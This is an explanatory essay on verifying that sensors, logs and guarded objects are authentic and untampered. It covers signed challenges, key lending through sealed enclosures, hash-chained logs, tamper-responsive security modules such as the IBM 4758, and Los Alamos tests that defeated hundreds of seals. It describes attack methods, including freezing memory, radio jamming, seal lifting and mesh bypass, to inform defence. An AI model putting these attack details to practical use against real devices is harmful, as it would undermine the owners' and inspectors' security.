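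A stronger reason is that the proof should not be transferable. The operator may be willing to show the inspectorate that a certain sensor is on the site, but not to give the inspectorate evidence it could pass to a newspaper. Since anyone can invent a record of a Schnorr session, the record proves nothing to the newspaper. But this holds only if the verifier is honest. Schnorr points out that a verifier can use the hash of the commitment and a message as its challenge, and so obtain a valid signature on that message. He recommends sending only a hash of the commitment, which prevents this. A stricter design makes the verifier commit to its challenge before it sees anything from the sensor.

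The third reason is tracking, which Schnorr's basic protocol does not prevent. The sensor sends the same public key every time, so anyone listening can follow it from place to place. To avoid that, the sensor has to prove that it holds one of the keys on an approved list without revealing which one. Orrù and Yun mention anonymous credentials among the uses of their protocol family. Revocation is harder with this approach, because a verifier that cannot tell the sensors apart needs an additional mechanism to exclude one of them.

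None of these reasons applies to the vault. Its sensor stays in one place, and the owner may want evidence to show an insurer, so a signed nonce with a label is the better choice.

### Keys on loan

Both methods show that something with access to the key has answered, but not where the key is or who else can use it. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) examines cases in which nobody holds the key in the ordinary sense. The key may be inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Alternatively, several computers may each hold a share of the key and sign jointly without putting it together. In either case, a program controls who may use the key and for what.

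The main example is a voter who wants to sell her vote. She generates her voting key inside a sealed environment that signs ballots only for Bob but signs any other message she asks it to. The buyer can check the program and pay her without risk. If the election office asks her to prove that she knows her key, she passes, because an ordinary proof of knowledge treats the voter and the sealed environment as a single prover.

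A plant operator allowed to generate a sensor's key could do much the same. The sealed environment would answer every identity challenge correctly, but between midnight and four it would also sign any reading a paying customer sent. The customer would never learn the key, so the operator could end the arrangement at any time.

To rule out such loans, Kelkar and colleagues propose a proof that requires the key to be exposed on the prover's side. In the simpler of their two versions, the prover gives the key to a program in a sealed environment. The program can show the key to the user, and the environment signs an attestation of this. The method assumes that nobody can run one sealed environment inside another and pass the key between them unseen. It also relies on hardware in which researchers have found serious flaws, and an attacker who breaks that hardware can produce false attestations.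 The basic version is not zero-knowledge, because the verifier can forward the attestation.

The second version uses a Bitcoin mining chip, which calculates hashes about a million times as fast as an ordinary processor and accepts only unencrypted input. The prover has to solve a series of hashing puzzles within a time limit, and each solution must contain a valid Schnorr-type proof. The puzzles are hard enough that the prover will almost certainly have to send the chip several proofs with the same commitment and different challenges. Two of those proofs reveal the key, by the same subtraction that exposes a sensor's key when it reuses *r*. Whoever operates the chip can therefore recover the key, while the verifier sees only one proof per puzzle and learns nothing about it.

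Kelkar and colleagues calculate that eight rounds with a recent mining chip are enough to defeat an adversary with 10,000 ordinary processors, while an old, cheap chip needs 12 rounds. They built a working version on the Ethereum blockchain, where checking one proof would have cost about $118 at the October 2023 prices they used.

The remedy suits voters better than sensors. It shows that at least one party has unrestricted use of the key, but others may have it too. The vault's owner instead wants the key confined to a single chip that will sign only its own readings. To get this, the owner has to control enrolment, obtain an attestation that the key is restricted in this way, and trust the hardware that protects the stored key.

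### Signing where the reading begins

In cameras already on sale, the image is unsigned until it reaches the signing hardware. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026), drawing on a Fast Company report, explains that Leica and Sony cameras with C2PA, a standard for signed records of a picture's origin, send the image from the sensor down an internal wire to the main processor, which then signs it. Someone could swap the image on the way, though it would be hard.

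The combined chip that hashes and signs its own recordings closes most of this gap. Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues built it to measure the voltages of heart muscle cells, using a decades-old 180-nanometre manufacturing process, and describe it in *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation for linking a physical process* (2026). *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026), an announcement from IOB, the Basel eye research institute that co-developed the chip, claims that there is no opportunity to tamper with the data before the chip secures them. That claim is reasonable for the wiring, but the chip would also sign a false voltage applied to its electrodes, so "foolproof" is too strong. The device is still a prototype, although its developers expect to be able to scale it up to cameras and phones.

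### Logs that survive missing readings

If a sensor signs each reading separately, whoever stores or forwards the readings can still delete inconvenient ones without invalidating the signatures on the rest. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before, so altering or removing a record breaks the link from the next. A signature on one record also covers all earlier records in the chain, so the sensor needs fewer signatures. A sensor that takes a reading every second and signs every hundredth makes 864 signatures a day instead of 86,400.

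A radio fault breaks the chain as thoroughly as a thief does. Saito (2025), in *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain*, gives each record a second link, to the record *a* steps back, so the chain survives the loss of any *a* − 1 records in a row, or two if *a* is 3. Every so often the sensor signs a checkpoint and sends its hash to a service that neither the sensor's operator nor the company handling the data controls. The service combines many hashes into a Merkle tree, joining them in pairs and then joining the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and publishes that hash on a blockchain. To check one entry among 1,024, a verifier needs only ten other hashes.

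Saito simulated 10,000 readings and randomly dropped up to half of them. With a checkpoint every 100 readings, adding a longer link greatly increased the share that could still be verified, but the benefit levelled off once *a* reached about 10.

An attacker would choose which readings to block, so the losses would not be random. Suppose *a* is 10, the sensor takes one reading a second, and checkpoints fall at readings 100 and 200. Someone who jams the radio for readings 190 to 199 cuts every path from the second checkpoint back to readings 101 to 189. After ten seconds of jamming, the owner can no longer verify those 89 readings, even though they arrived intact. More frequent checkpoints limit the damage but require more signatures. Gaps shorter than *a* leave the chain intact, so the verifier should count them as it counts missed replies.

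The end of the log needs separate protection because if an attacker deletes the last records, no later record reveals the gap. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) includes this attack, called truncation, in its security analysis, and its method depends on a trusted place to store the top hash. If checkpoints arrive there on a fixed schedule, a shortened log is easy to spot.

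The published hashes also limit what a thief can do with the key that leaked on Tuesday. The thief can sign a false reading and date it Monday, but cannot insert it into a tree whose top hash the service published on Monday night. Saito's earlier work on radio tags used this method to keep records verifiable after a key leaked or a certificate expired.

Saito's sensors manage their own keys without a central authority, which is convenient after a disaster, one of the uses he has in mind. The key shows that the same device made all the records, but somebody still has to establish which device it is. He says his method verifies the integrity of the reported data but not the behaviour of the device, which he assumes is tamper-evident.

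### Proofs about readings that stay private

A signature is valid only for the exact data that was signed. If a newspaper blurs a bystander's face in a signed photograph, the hash changes and verification fails. Verification also requires the signed data, and a plant operator may be willing to prove that its readings are within a limit but not to hand them over. Zero-knowledge proofs can handle both cases because they can prove that a whole calculation was done correctly, not just possession of a key.

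In 2021 Los Alamos National Laboratory described how this might work at a uranium enrichment plant. Sensors sign their data, and a program combines the data to check the enrichment level that the operator has declared. The program also produces a zk-SNARK, a short proof that anyone can check without further contact with whoever produced it. International regulators can use the proof to check the declaration without seeing the sensor data or, if the operator prefers, the exact enrichment level. A similar proof could show that somebody adjusted the colours of a signed video but spliced nothing in.

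The plant was only an example of a possible use. Two of the laboratory's researchers had built a program that proves a given neural network processed given inputs correctly, and tried it on a network that recognises handwritten numbers. One of them, Michael Dixon, considered the mathematics settled and thought the main difficulties were scale and working out exactly what to prove.

At the enrichment plant, an operator could truthfully prove that "signed readings show the permitted level" by using six sensors that showed it and leaving out a seventh that didn't. To prevent this, the regulators would have to specify in advance which sensors and what period the proof must cover, and how many missing readings they will accept. They would also have to check each sensor's key against the current revocation list, or make that check part of the proof. Even then, an operator could obtain a valid proof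 of a false declaration by placing a sample of the permitted material in front of a detector.

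## Hardware that erases its secret when opened

Every check described so far fails if an attacker can copy the sensor's key, and a sensor may spend years in a building controlled by the party being monitored. A tamper-resistant casing makes copying the key slow and expensive. A tamper-evident casing, like a seal, leaves a trace that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive casing detects an intrusion as it happens and erases the key.

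*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) uses "tamper-proof" only for measures that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat. A device may not meet that definition for long, since the electron microscopes that attackers use to study chips are getting cheaper.

A strong enclosure alone does not delay an attacker for long. In *Can't Touch This*, Götte and Scheuermann (2022) cite a 1973 lecture on US communications security for the claim that even the best safes hold off an expert for only several minutes. UL's longest rating is an hour of net working time, but an attacker may have weeks. Steel has not become much harder since 1973, so Götte and Scheuermann consider erasing the secret essential against a well-equipped opponent.

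### One intrusion into an IBM 4758

The best-documented example is the IBM 4758, a hardware security module that banks used in the early 2000s to protect keys and customers' PINs. According to *Tamper Resistance*, it was the first commercial product to reach the highest level of tamper resistance then set by the US government.

An intrusion into such a module is a race. Let *t*(reach) be the time from the first damage that the sensors can register until the attacker can read the key. The owner wins if

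*t*(detect) + *t*(erase) < *t*(reach).

Any work the attacker does before that first damage doesn't count against their time. Attackers could often open the earliest modules without triggering the erasure at all. The makers ran the key memory's power supply through switches in the lid, so lifting the lid destroyed the key, but an attacker who cut through the side of the casing never touched the switches.

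An attacker opening a 4758 first reaches the potting, a solid block of resin around the electronics that is slow and messy to remove. In theory, scraping it off should also damage the components, but *Tamper Resistance* says that in practice it just takes patience.

A membrane beneath the outer potting contains four overlapping zigzag patterns of conducting material. A circuit inside the module monitors them and triggers the alarm if they are cut or shorted. IBM made the membrane and the potting from chemically similar materials, so an attacker has difficulty finding the conductors, let alone exposing them intact. An earlier IBM system used fine wire wound loosely through epoxy, which is easier to expose. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov showed that this kind of protection can be weak by uncovering the battery-powered chip of a Vasco Digipass 270 while it was still live.

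The next layer is an aluminium shield, which blocks radio signals that might reveal the key while the module computes. It sits inside the membrane so that an attacker would have to get through the mesh before cutting a slot in the shield that would act as an antenna. The circuits and the key memory are at the centre. Temperature and radiation sensors guard the memory, and a later model, the 4767, also monitors its supply voltage. A battery keeps the sensors, the alarm circuit and the memory running when the host computer is off. When the alarm goes off, the module erases its keys, which is called zeroization.

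The width of the mesh's tracks determines the smallest hole that the mesh is sure to detect. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues show that if the layers overlap without gaps, a drill twice as wide as a track is certain to sever one. If there are visible gaps as wide as the tracks, the drill has to be three times as wide. They estimate that the envelope of the IBM 4765, another successor, reliably detects holes from about 300 micrometres.

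An attacker may also try to bypass a patch of the mesh electrically before removing it. Some modules measure the mesh's resistance to detect this. Götte and Scheuermann calculate that bypassing a 5-millimetre square patch of a 100-millimetre square mesh changes the resistance by only 0.25%. The circuit therefore needs at least nine bits of precision, and the mesh material must be stable enough that ordinary warming doesn't hide the change.

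### Why cold helps the attacker

Memory chips retain their contents for a while after losing power, an effect called memory remanence, so erasure can take longer than a designer expects. Static RAM, which usually holds the keys, can retain data for several seconds below about −20 °C and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

If the alarm circuit erases the key only by cutting the power, *t*(erase) includes the time the memory takes to fade. Suppose an attacker needs 30 seconds to read the memory after breaking the mesh. At room temperature the key should be gone by then, but in a deeply frozen module it may still be readable.

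A circuit that overwrites the key is much faster, as long as it still has power and works at that temperature. Götte and Scheuermann also consider an attacker who destroys the erasing circuit with a hammer or a gun before it can act. They say the circuit must either be tough enough to finish erasing or sit in a module so brittle that the secrets are sure to be destroyed first.

Storing the same data for years causes another kind of remanence. *Tamper Resistance* describes a security module that had held the same master keys for years. When it was switched on again, about 90% of the relevant memory bits took their old values. For a 128-bit key with 13 wrong bits in unknown positions, an attacker would have to search about 2 × 10¹⁷ possibilities instead of 3 × 10³⁸, which is feasible for a well-funded one. Designers can reduce the effect by regularly inverting the stored bits, so that no memory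 cell holds the same value for long. Ionising radiation can also make memory retain data, so the better modules have a radiation alarm.

Testing a module for memory remanence gives only limited reassurance. A module may pass with one make of memory chip and fail with the same make bought a year later, because the manufacturer has no reason to keep remanence constant.

The main defence is a temperature alarm that erases the key before the memory gets too cold to lose it quickly. But aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, so a module with this defence may destroy its keys on the way to the customer. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers usually send such devices by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. The IBM 4765 is specified for use only between 10 and 35 °C, which would suit a heated vault but not an electricity meter on an outside wall.

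### What a level 4 certificate requires

The US government's standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, has four levels. At levels 3 and 4, a module must detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its critical secrets. The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019 and takes its requirements from international standards.

At level 4, the protective envelope must surround the module completely and have a very high chance of detecting penetration from any direction. When penetration is detected, the module must immediately erase all unprotected secrets, whether or not it has outside power. It must also shut down or erase its secrets if the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, and it must resist attacks that cause errors in its calculations.

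Under the previous version, the difference between the top two levels could be large. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) compares a level 3 Amazon module, which has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a tamper switch, with the level 4 IBM 4767, which has a continuously monitored envelope. *Tamper Resistance* says that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack.

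A module's certification level still doesn't show how fine its mesh is. HP's Atalla module obtained certificates at both levels, and Immler and colleagues found only one apparent difference between the two versions, in their protection against abnormal temperatures and similar conditions. The module's mesh had tracks and gaps one millimetre wide. By the geometry above, a single layer of such tracks is sure to detect only holes of about 3 millimetres or more, ten times the minimum for IBM's envelope. The owner of a vault should ask for the smallest detectable hole as well as the certificate.

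A chip small enough to attach to a diamond would be more like a smart card than a 4758. In 1995 the chip maker STM introduced a card chip with a sensor line running back and forth across its surface. If the chip detected a break in the line when it was switched on, it overwrote its keys. But such a chip has no battery, so an attacker can work on it while it is off. *Tamper Resistance* describes attacking an unpowered shield as straightforward with a focused ion beam workstation, a microscopic milling machine that rents for about $100 an hour. To protect its key from this attack, a chip therefore needs its own power source or a key that doesn't exist while the power is off.

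### Making the enclosure part of the key

A battery also adds bulk, narrows the range of temperatures the module can tolerate and limits how long the owner can store it. When the battery runs flat, the keys are lost. The manufacturer has to arm the module at the factory, and it must stay armed throughout shipping, when vibration and temperature are often at their worst.

Immler and colleagues use the enclosure as a physical unclonable function to avoid this. Their cover is a flexible circuit board with 16 electrodes running one way and 16 the other, which gives 256 sensing points. Each point combines about 1,800 tiny crossings of tracks. Small manufacturing differences give each point a slightly different capacitance, or ability to hold electric charge, and the device derives a key from the pattern. It starts up as follows:

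1. A circuit under the cover checks the tracks for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures the capacitances and uses correction data stored at the factory to remove noise.
3. It reconstructs the key and decrypts the device's secrets.
4. It keeps monitoring the cover and erases the decrypted secrets if it detects an intrusion.

When the device is off, no usable key is in memory, so the device doesn't have to erase one before an intruder can read it. Damaging the cover changes the capacitances, which should permanently prevent the device from regenerating the key. Once the device is running, the secrets are in memory again, and it must erase them before an intruder can read them.

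In theory, comparing neighbouring electrodes gives 128 differences with about 5.5 bits of randomness each, or 704 bits in total, which is ample for the key. The tracks and gaps are 100 micrometres wide, so the cover is certain to detect a 300-micrometre hole. As a rule of thumb, a drill that narrow can reach only about 4.5 millimetres, and the circuit board lies 7.4 millimetres below the surface of the cover. The researchers therefore expect a practical attack to need a hole of at least 0.5 millimetres. They made 115 covers and tested samples with physical attacks and environmental changes, aiming for security comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2. Their attacker model includes penetrating the mesh but not removing the whole cover, which they consider impractical.

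Noise correction is difficult because capacitances change with temperature, so the device has to tolerate some deviation from the factory measurement. Suppose a hot day changes ten of the 128 differences enough to cause errors, and a drill changes six. An error-correcting code strong enough for the hot day will also correct the drill's six errors, and the device will recover the key despite the attack. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes this as a dilemma between sensitivity to attack and tolerance of the environment, and warns that correcting the effects of an attack would destroy the enclosure's security concept. The code therefore has to correct ordinary noise and little more.

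### Listening for an intruder by radio

A mesh is hard to wrap around something as large as a server. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a new object changes the received signal. If the signal differs too much from a reference measurement, the system raises an alarm.

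The researchers tested this with a robot that lowered metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. They then moved to a working Dell server with spinning fans and a processor that alternated between idling and full load. Over ten days, they repeatedly inserted a 1-millimetre needle to a depth of 40 millimetres at 117 positions.

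The researchers detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions with a laboratory instrument and an alarm threshold that gave no false alarms. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 positions, missing 8% to 23%. These figures don't cover the whole server. The robot could reach 170 positions, but the researchers excluded most of the other 53 because the antennas covered that region poorly. Areas close to the walls of the case are also hard to monitor.

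The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the data, which makes the absence of false alarms less impressive. A manufacturer would have to choose it in advance, for a device that might run for ten years instead of ten days. The system was also slow for an alarm circuit. One measurement took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap chips, and the prototype averaged ten measurements at a time, so each average took 2.5 or 7 seconds. All of that time counts towards *t*(detect). The researchers had not optimised the speed and expected to improve it.

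They also assumed that an attacker could not calculate how an intrusion would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, drop this assumption, because an attacker could measure a copy of the computer and transmit a false signal to hide the needle. They put a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two states, inside the case. Changing the states changes the expected signal, so an attacker who doesn't know which of the 2⁶⁴ possible settings is in use can't tell which signal to imitate.

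The researchers tried 250 needle positions in a desktop computer, inserting a 0.3-millimetre needle to a depth of 20 millimetres. With 7 gigahertz of bandwidth, the system detected every insertion, but radio regulators may object to a device that uses so much spectrum. With only 20 megahertz, it missed 77.2%. When the reflectors were set randomly, the miss rate in one 20-megahertz band ranged from 36% to 70%, so the reflectors can improve detection, but how much depends heavily on the setting. Always using the best setting would remove the unpredictability that made the panel useful against forged signals.

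### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann make a coarse mesh harder to attack by rotating it around the stationary electronics. An attacker has to stop the mesh or work on it while it moves. An accelerometer on the rotating part measures the outward acceleration

*a* = *ω*²*r*,

where *ω* is the speed of rotation and *r* the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and a radius of 10 centimetres, this is more than 100 times the acceleration of gravity. Halving the speed cuts the reading to a quarter, which even a cheap sensor can detect.

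A person could not survive turning with the mesh at that speed, so the attacker would need a robot. To keep a tool within a 5-millimetre window for ten seconds, the robot would have to match the mesh's speed to within 0.048 revolutions per minute, or about 50 parts per million. Götte and Scheuermann consider it infeasible for a robot to do this and also disable the mesh.

Their prototype, built around a space for a small single-board computer, exceeded 1,000 revolutions per minute when clamped to a workbench. They tested an automotive accelerometer 55 millimetres from the axis. After calibration, its error was below 0.5% at speeds above 300 revolutions per minute but reached 8% at 95 revolutions per minute. These results support the braking detector, but the researchers did not try to break through the moving mesh, so they did not measure the smallest intrusion the system can detect or how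 often it misses attacks.

The mesh moves slowest near the shaft, where it also has an opening. A second rotating disc inside could reduce the space available to an attacker, but would add moving parts. Vibration is less of a problem than one might expect. According to Götte and Scheuermann, a car crash at 30 kilometres per hour subjects the car's structure to about 10 times the acceleration of gravity, roughly a tenth of what the sensor measures in normal rotation.

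| Design | Smallest intrusion | What happens without power | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed mesh (IBM 4765) | Hole of about 0.3 mm, estimated from the mesh | Keys are lost when the battery runs flat | Cold and vibration during shipping |
| Capacitive PUF cover | Hole of 0.3 mm, by design | The key disappears and returns at start-up if the cover is intact | Error correction may hide damage |
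| Radio monitoring | Needle of 0.1 mm in an empty box; the server test used 1 mm | The system must assume an intrusion | Areas near the walls or out of the antennas' range |
| Rotating mesh | Not measured | A large laptop battery lasts about 10 hours | The shaft |

None of these suits every part of the vault. A PUF cover could protect a small sensor on the pedestal, while a radio system or a rotating mesh makes more sense for the larger computer that collects the readings.

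### How protected devices have failed

Ross Anderson and his students tried to attack the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through its hardware. But Anderson and Mike Bond found design flaws in the command interface of the banking application that most owners ran. A programmer with access to the host computer could use a series of commands to make the module leak PINs or keys without breaking the mesh and setting off the alarm.

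Other modules had similar weaknesses. Bond and two colleagues found that a software function in the Chrysalis-ITS Luna CA3 could authorise the export of live keys without proper authentication. Campana and Bédrune's 2019 attack also exploited software. *Tamper Resistance* adds that many banks buy expensive modules to comply with the rules, then rely on other access controls to protect the modules from attack. A sensor, by contrast, needs very few commands. If it can only sign its own readings and answer labelled challenges, an attacker has much less software to exploit.

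Cheaper devices have also failed physically. Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University examined two PIN entry terminals in 2008, in *Thinking Inside the Box*. According to Staat and colleagues, probing with a needle bypassed the tamper protection of both and gave access to card details and PINs. The study's subtitle describes such failures as failures of the whole system. This fits a terminal, where the card data and the PIN have to pass through parts of the device outside the best-protected chip. A sensor is vulnerable in the same way if the mesh covers the key but not the wire that carries the readings.

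Attackers have also broken single chips with strong protection. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) mentions a successful attack on a Trusted Platform Module, the security chip found in many computers. It also points out that erasing keys does not stop someone from studying the circuit itself, so an attacker can practise on purchased copies.

In 2021, Staat and colleagues knew of no public report of a successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art hardware security module. This is some evidence that the modules are secure, but manufacturers keep their designs secret and the most capable attackers have little reason to publish. The years of open attempts on the 4758 are better evidence, although they apply only to that design and the tools of the time.

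### Alarms that destroy the monitor

A false alarm from an ordinary burglar alarm wastes a guard's time, but one from a tamper-responsive sensor also destroys the identity that made its readings credible. Vibration, power surges and electrical interference can cause false alarms, and *Tamper Resistance* names temperature as the worst problem. Anderson's team has bought modules on eBay that did not work when they arrived.

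False alarms matter even if each device rarely has one. Suppose an owner has 1,000 sensors, and each erases its key by mistake once in 20 years. The owner will see 50 false erasures a year, or about one a week. If the sensors also detect one real attack a year, only one erasure in 51 is genuine. Staff will soon treat a blank sensor as a routine fault and send for a replacement, which helps an attacker.

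The watched party may also trigger the erasure on purpose to disable the monitor. Staat and colleagues write that jamming their radio system gives an attacker no advantage, because it triggers the tamper response. This is true of a thief who wants the secrets inside a server, but not of someone who wants a monitor to stop working. In another design, chilling the casing or shaking it hard enough might also trigger the erasure, and the watched party can blame the heating or a careless cleaner.

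Hardware security modules come from banking, where losing a key usually does less harm than having it stolen because the bank has a backup. A monitor's owner has to weigh these risks differently because the watched party could benefit from causing an erasure. To remove that benefit, the owner should respond to each erasure as to any other gap in the monitor's reports, for example by posting a guard beside the pedestal.

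It also helps to erase the key immediately only if an attacker could reach it before a person could respond. A moderate rise in temperature could raise an alarm and make the sensor mark its readings as suspect, while a break in the mesh would still erase the key immediately. But the temperature threshold for erasure must stay clear of the range in which memory holds its contents. An attacker who knows both thresholds can work between them, so the lower one is useful only if someone responds to the alarm by inspecting the sensor.

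A second sensor with its own key and power supply makes blinding harder, especially if it uses a different kind of tamper detector. Götte and Scheuermann suggest keeping a spare of their module running, so that a failing module could transfer its secrets to the spare before deleting them. This works well for a server that holds valuable data. But a sensor should never export its identity key, so its spare needs a separate identity, enrolled in advance.

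### Before sealing and after erasure

If an attacker replaces a chip or adds a transmitter before the enclosure is sealed, the mesh will protect the altered device just as it would a genuine one. In the radio and PUF designs, the first measurement would record the altered state as normal.

According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden and cited by Staat and colleagues, the US National Security Agency could intercept hardware in transit and modify it in ways the recipient had almost no chance of detecting. Modern chip packaging may make such changes harder to find. Its complexity, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, hinders both attackers looking for a particular security feature and defenders looking for hidden malicious circuits.

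The owner therefore has to control the assembly or check it independently, for example by buying extra devices and taking apart a random sample before trusting the rest. This finds widespread substitution more reliably than a single altered device. If 5 devices in a batch of 100 are altered, taking apart 20 at random will find at least one with a probability of about 0.68, but if only one is altered, the probability is 0.20. After sealing, an armed module with a factory key can protect itself during shipping. If it arrives with the key intact and can prove its identity, probably no one has opened it since it was sealed.

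Designs that allow resealing also need to guard against misuse of that procedure. Staat and colleagues see an advantage in letting an owner open a radio-monitored case, repair it and record a new reference signal. But an attacker who can trigger the same procedure could open the case, alter it and have the system accept the result. Gradually updating the reference to allow for ageing carries a similar risk, since an attacker might make changes slowly enough for the updates to incorporate them. The researchers say this needs further study.

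After a bank's module erases its keys, staff have to reload them from a backup, and this step has often been the weakest part of the process. Banks split the master key into two or three components held by different departments, so that no one person had the whole key. According to *Tamper Resistance*, managers often gave all the components to the maintenance engineer to save themselves trouble. In one case, a dishonest engineer persuaded them to enter the keys through a laptop that was recording everything they typed.

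A sensor that only signs readings can avoid this procedure because it needs no backup of its secret key. The verifier can still check old signatures with the old public key. After an erasure, the owner revokes that key from the time of the last trusted reading, inspects or replaces the device, and has it generate a new key. The device must then go through enrolment again. Skipping the inspection would be dangerous because an erased sensor can no longer prove that it is the original, and the watched party may have swapped it for a copy.

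Potting makes inspection difficult because opening the block usually destroys the device. It may be cheaper to replace the sensor and send the old one to a laboratory. Götte and Scheuermann's module is easier to repair because it has no permanent potting. They propose that the operator give a trusted technician a cryptographic token to switch off one specific module during a set period. After the repair, the module uses its identity to show that the work went as intended. For sensitive systems, the operator can also require several independent witnesses. The technician remains a risk because the mesh is off during the repair and the module's report cannot reveal every component someone might have added.

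## Fixing the tag to the object and the signature to the scene

When Curiel proposed his signing chip in the Alignment Research Center thread, another commenter replied in the role of the thief. The thief has no use for the chip, so he detaches it, leaves it in the vault and takes the diamond. If the chip is attached too firmly to remove, he brings a diamond cutter, cuts off the part of the stone that carries the chip, and takes the rest.

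Either way, the chip keeps answering challenges. Its key is safe, its nonces are fresh, and it replies from the right place because it hasn't moved. Its answers show the verifier that the chip is in the vault, but they are useful evidence that the diamond is there too only if they would probably stop once the diamond was gone. If the owner puts the chance of a theft at 1%, and a thief would leave the chip working 95% of the time, a valid answer lowers the owner's estimate to about 0.95%, and stronger cryptography would not lower it further. If thieves could leave the chip working only 1% of the time, the same answer would lower the estimate to about 0.01%.

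Seal specialists use the term "lifting" for moving a tag from one object to another without detection (Johnston and Warner, 2010, *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*). Johnston and Warner distinguish a security tag, which has to resist both counterfeiting and lifting, from a token, which accompanies an object and only has to resist counterfeiting. By this distinction, a signing chip that is weakly attached to its object is a token.

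### Glue and fragile tags

The simplest remedy is a tag that breaks when removed. The owner glues the chip to the stone, then enrols it by recording the chip's public key, the stone's weight and measurements, and close-up photographs of the joint. A remote verifier can check only the signature, while a visiting inspector can also compare the joint with the photographs. A copied chip fails the signature check because it lacks the private key, and a transplanted one should show a torn antenna or disturbed glue.

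Ordinary identification tags offer little of this protection. According to *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005), bar codes, radio tags and contact memory buttons are generally easy to remove and reapply. A tag made to be fragile is better, but an attacker can buy the same adhesive and try solvents, heat and thin blades on it until one works.

No glue is strong enough to stop the diamond cutter, so Curiel suggested putting fragile chips on every side. The chips would also force the thief to leave more of the stone behind.

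### Seals around a container

The owner can instead seal the diamond in a box. At enrolment, the owner checks that the diamond is inside, seals the box, and records the seal's number and any marks unique to it. At inspection, someone compares the seal with the record and looks for damage. A thief who wants to move the seal to another box has to open and reclose the seal, which should leave a trace. A counterfeit seal should lack the finer marks.

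Johnston and Garcia (2001), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, point out that tags and seals need each other's properties. A tag must reveal tampering, or a thief can remove it unnoticed. Seals also need unique fingerprints so that a thief can't replace them with duplicates.

A seal on the lid can't show whether there is a hole in the back, so the inspector has to examine the whole box. A thief may also take the box with the seal intact. One commenter in the contest thread imagined thieves carrying off the entire vault to break into later, and concluded that the vault needed sensors on the outside too.

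### The Los Alamos tests

Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent about 15 years attacking seals. The team counted a seal as defeated only if someone could open it and then reseal with the original or a counterfeit without the inspector noticing.

Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reports attacks on 244 seal designs, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, whose prices differed by a factor of 10,000. The team defeated all of them and never needed high-tech tools. The paper's table covers the fastest attack on each design by one well-practised person working alone.

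| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The last row understates the preparation time, because becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than thinking of it. Price barely predicted quality. Each extra dollar per seal added an average of 0.3 seconds to the time an attacker needed, and the correlation between price and attack time was only 0.10. According to Johnston and Warner, more than half the designs were in use for critical applications, and 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards.

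In earlier tests, researchers also learned to spoof all 79 passive seals covered in *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, and Johnston and Garcia defeated all 94 seals in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*.

The attack times are better established than the claim that inspectors would have missed every attack. The team ran blind or double-blind tests with the seals' actual users or inspectors for only 7% of its 393 attacks. For another 7%, users examined attacked seals more informally and found nothing. For 52%, users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work, and for the remaining 34% the team relied on its own judgement. However, inspectors who know they are being tested are unusually alert, and Johnston and Garcia observe that managers often send their best ones. In a separate experiment on consumer packaging, 71 tamper-detection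 experts did no better than random guessing at spotting products that a college student had tampered with using simple methods.

More careful inspection would catch many of these attacks. Johnston and Garcia grade a defeat by the inspection it survives:

1. the usual inspection;
2. an unusually careful look at the outside;
3. opening the seal and examining the inside as well;
4. state-of-the-art forensic analysis.

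They gave about 15% of 289 defeats the top grade because they knew of no way to detect them. In 2006, Johnston judged that 60% of the attacks were simple and cheap to counter, mostly by changing how people install and inspect the seals, and that another 27% could be countered with more effort. He recommends letting inspectors practise on samples of attacked seals.

Stricter inspection can also cause false alarms, because an inspector who looks harder for scratches will sometimes mistake ordinary wear for tampering. At 26,000 seals a year, wrongly rejecting 1% would mean 260 false alarms, each of which might lead to an accusation against whoever had custody of the container.

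### Storing evidence that nothing has happened

Johnston thinks conventional seals have a more basic flaw. They have to preserve evidence of an intrusion until the inspector comes, which gives the intruder time to repair the damage or fit a new seal. His team's "anti-evidence" seals instead start with secret information showing that nobody has opened the container, and opening it erases that information. They apply the same principle as key erasure, using cheap parts.

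One prototype seal, the Time Trap, contains less than $8 worth of parts and calculates a code that changes over time and that outsiders cannot predict. It shows the current code only when somebody opens the container, and erases all future codes at the same moment. An inspector who opens the container at 1:22 compares the code shown with the one expected for 1:22. If a thief already opened it at noon, the seal can no longer produce the right code.

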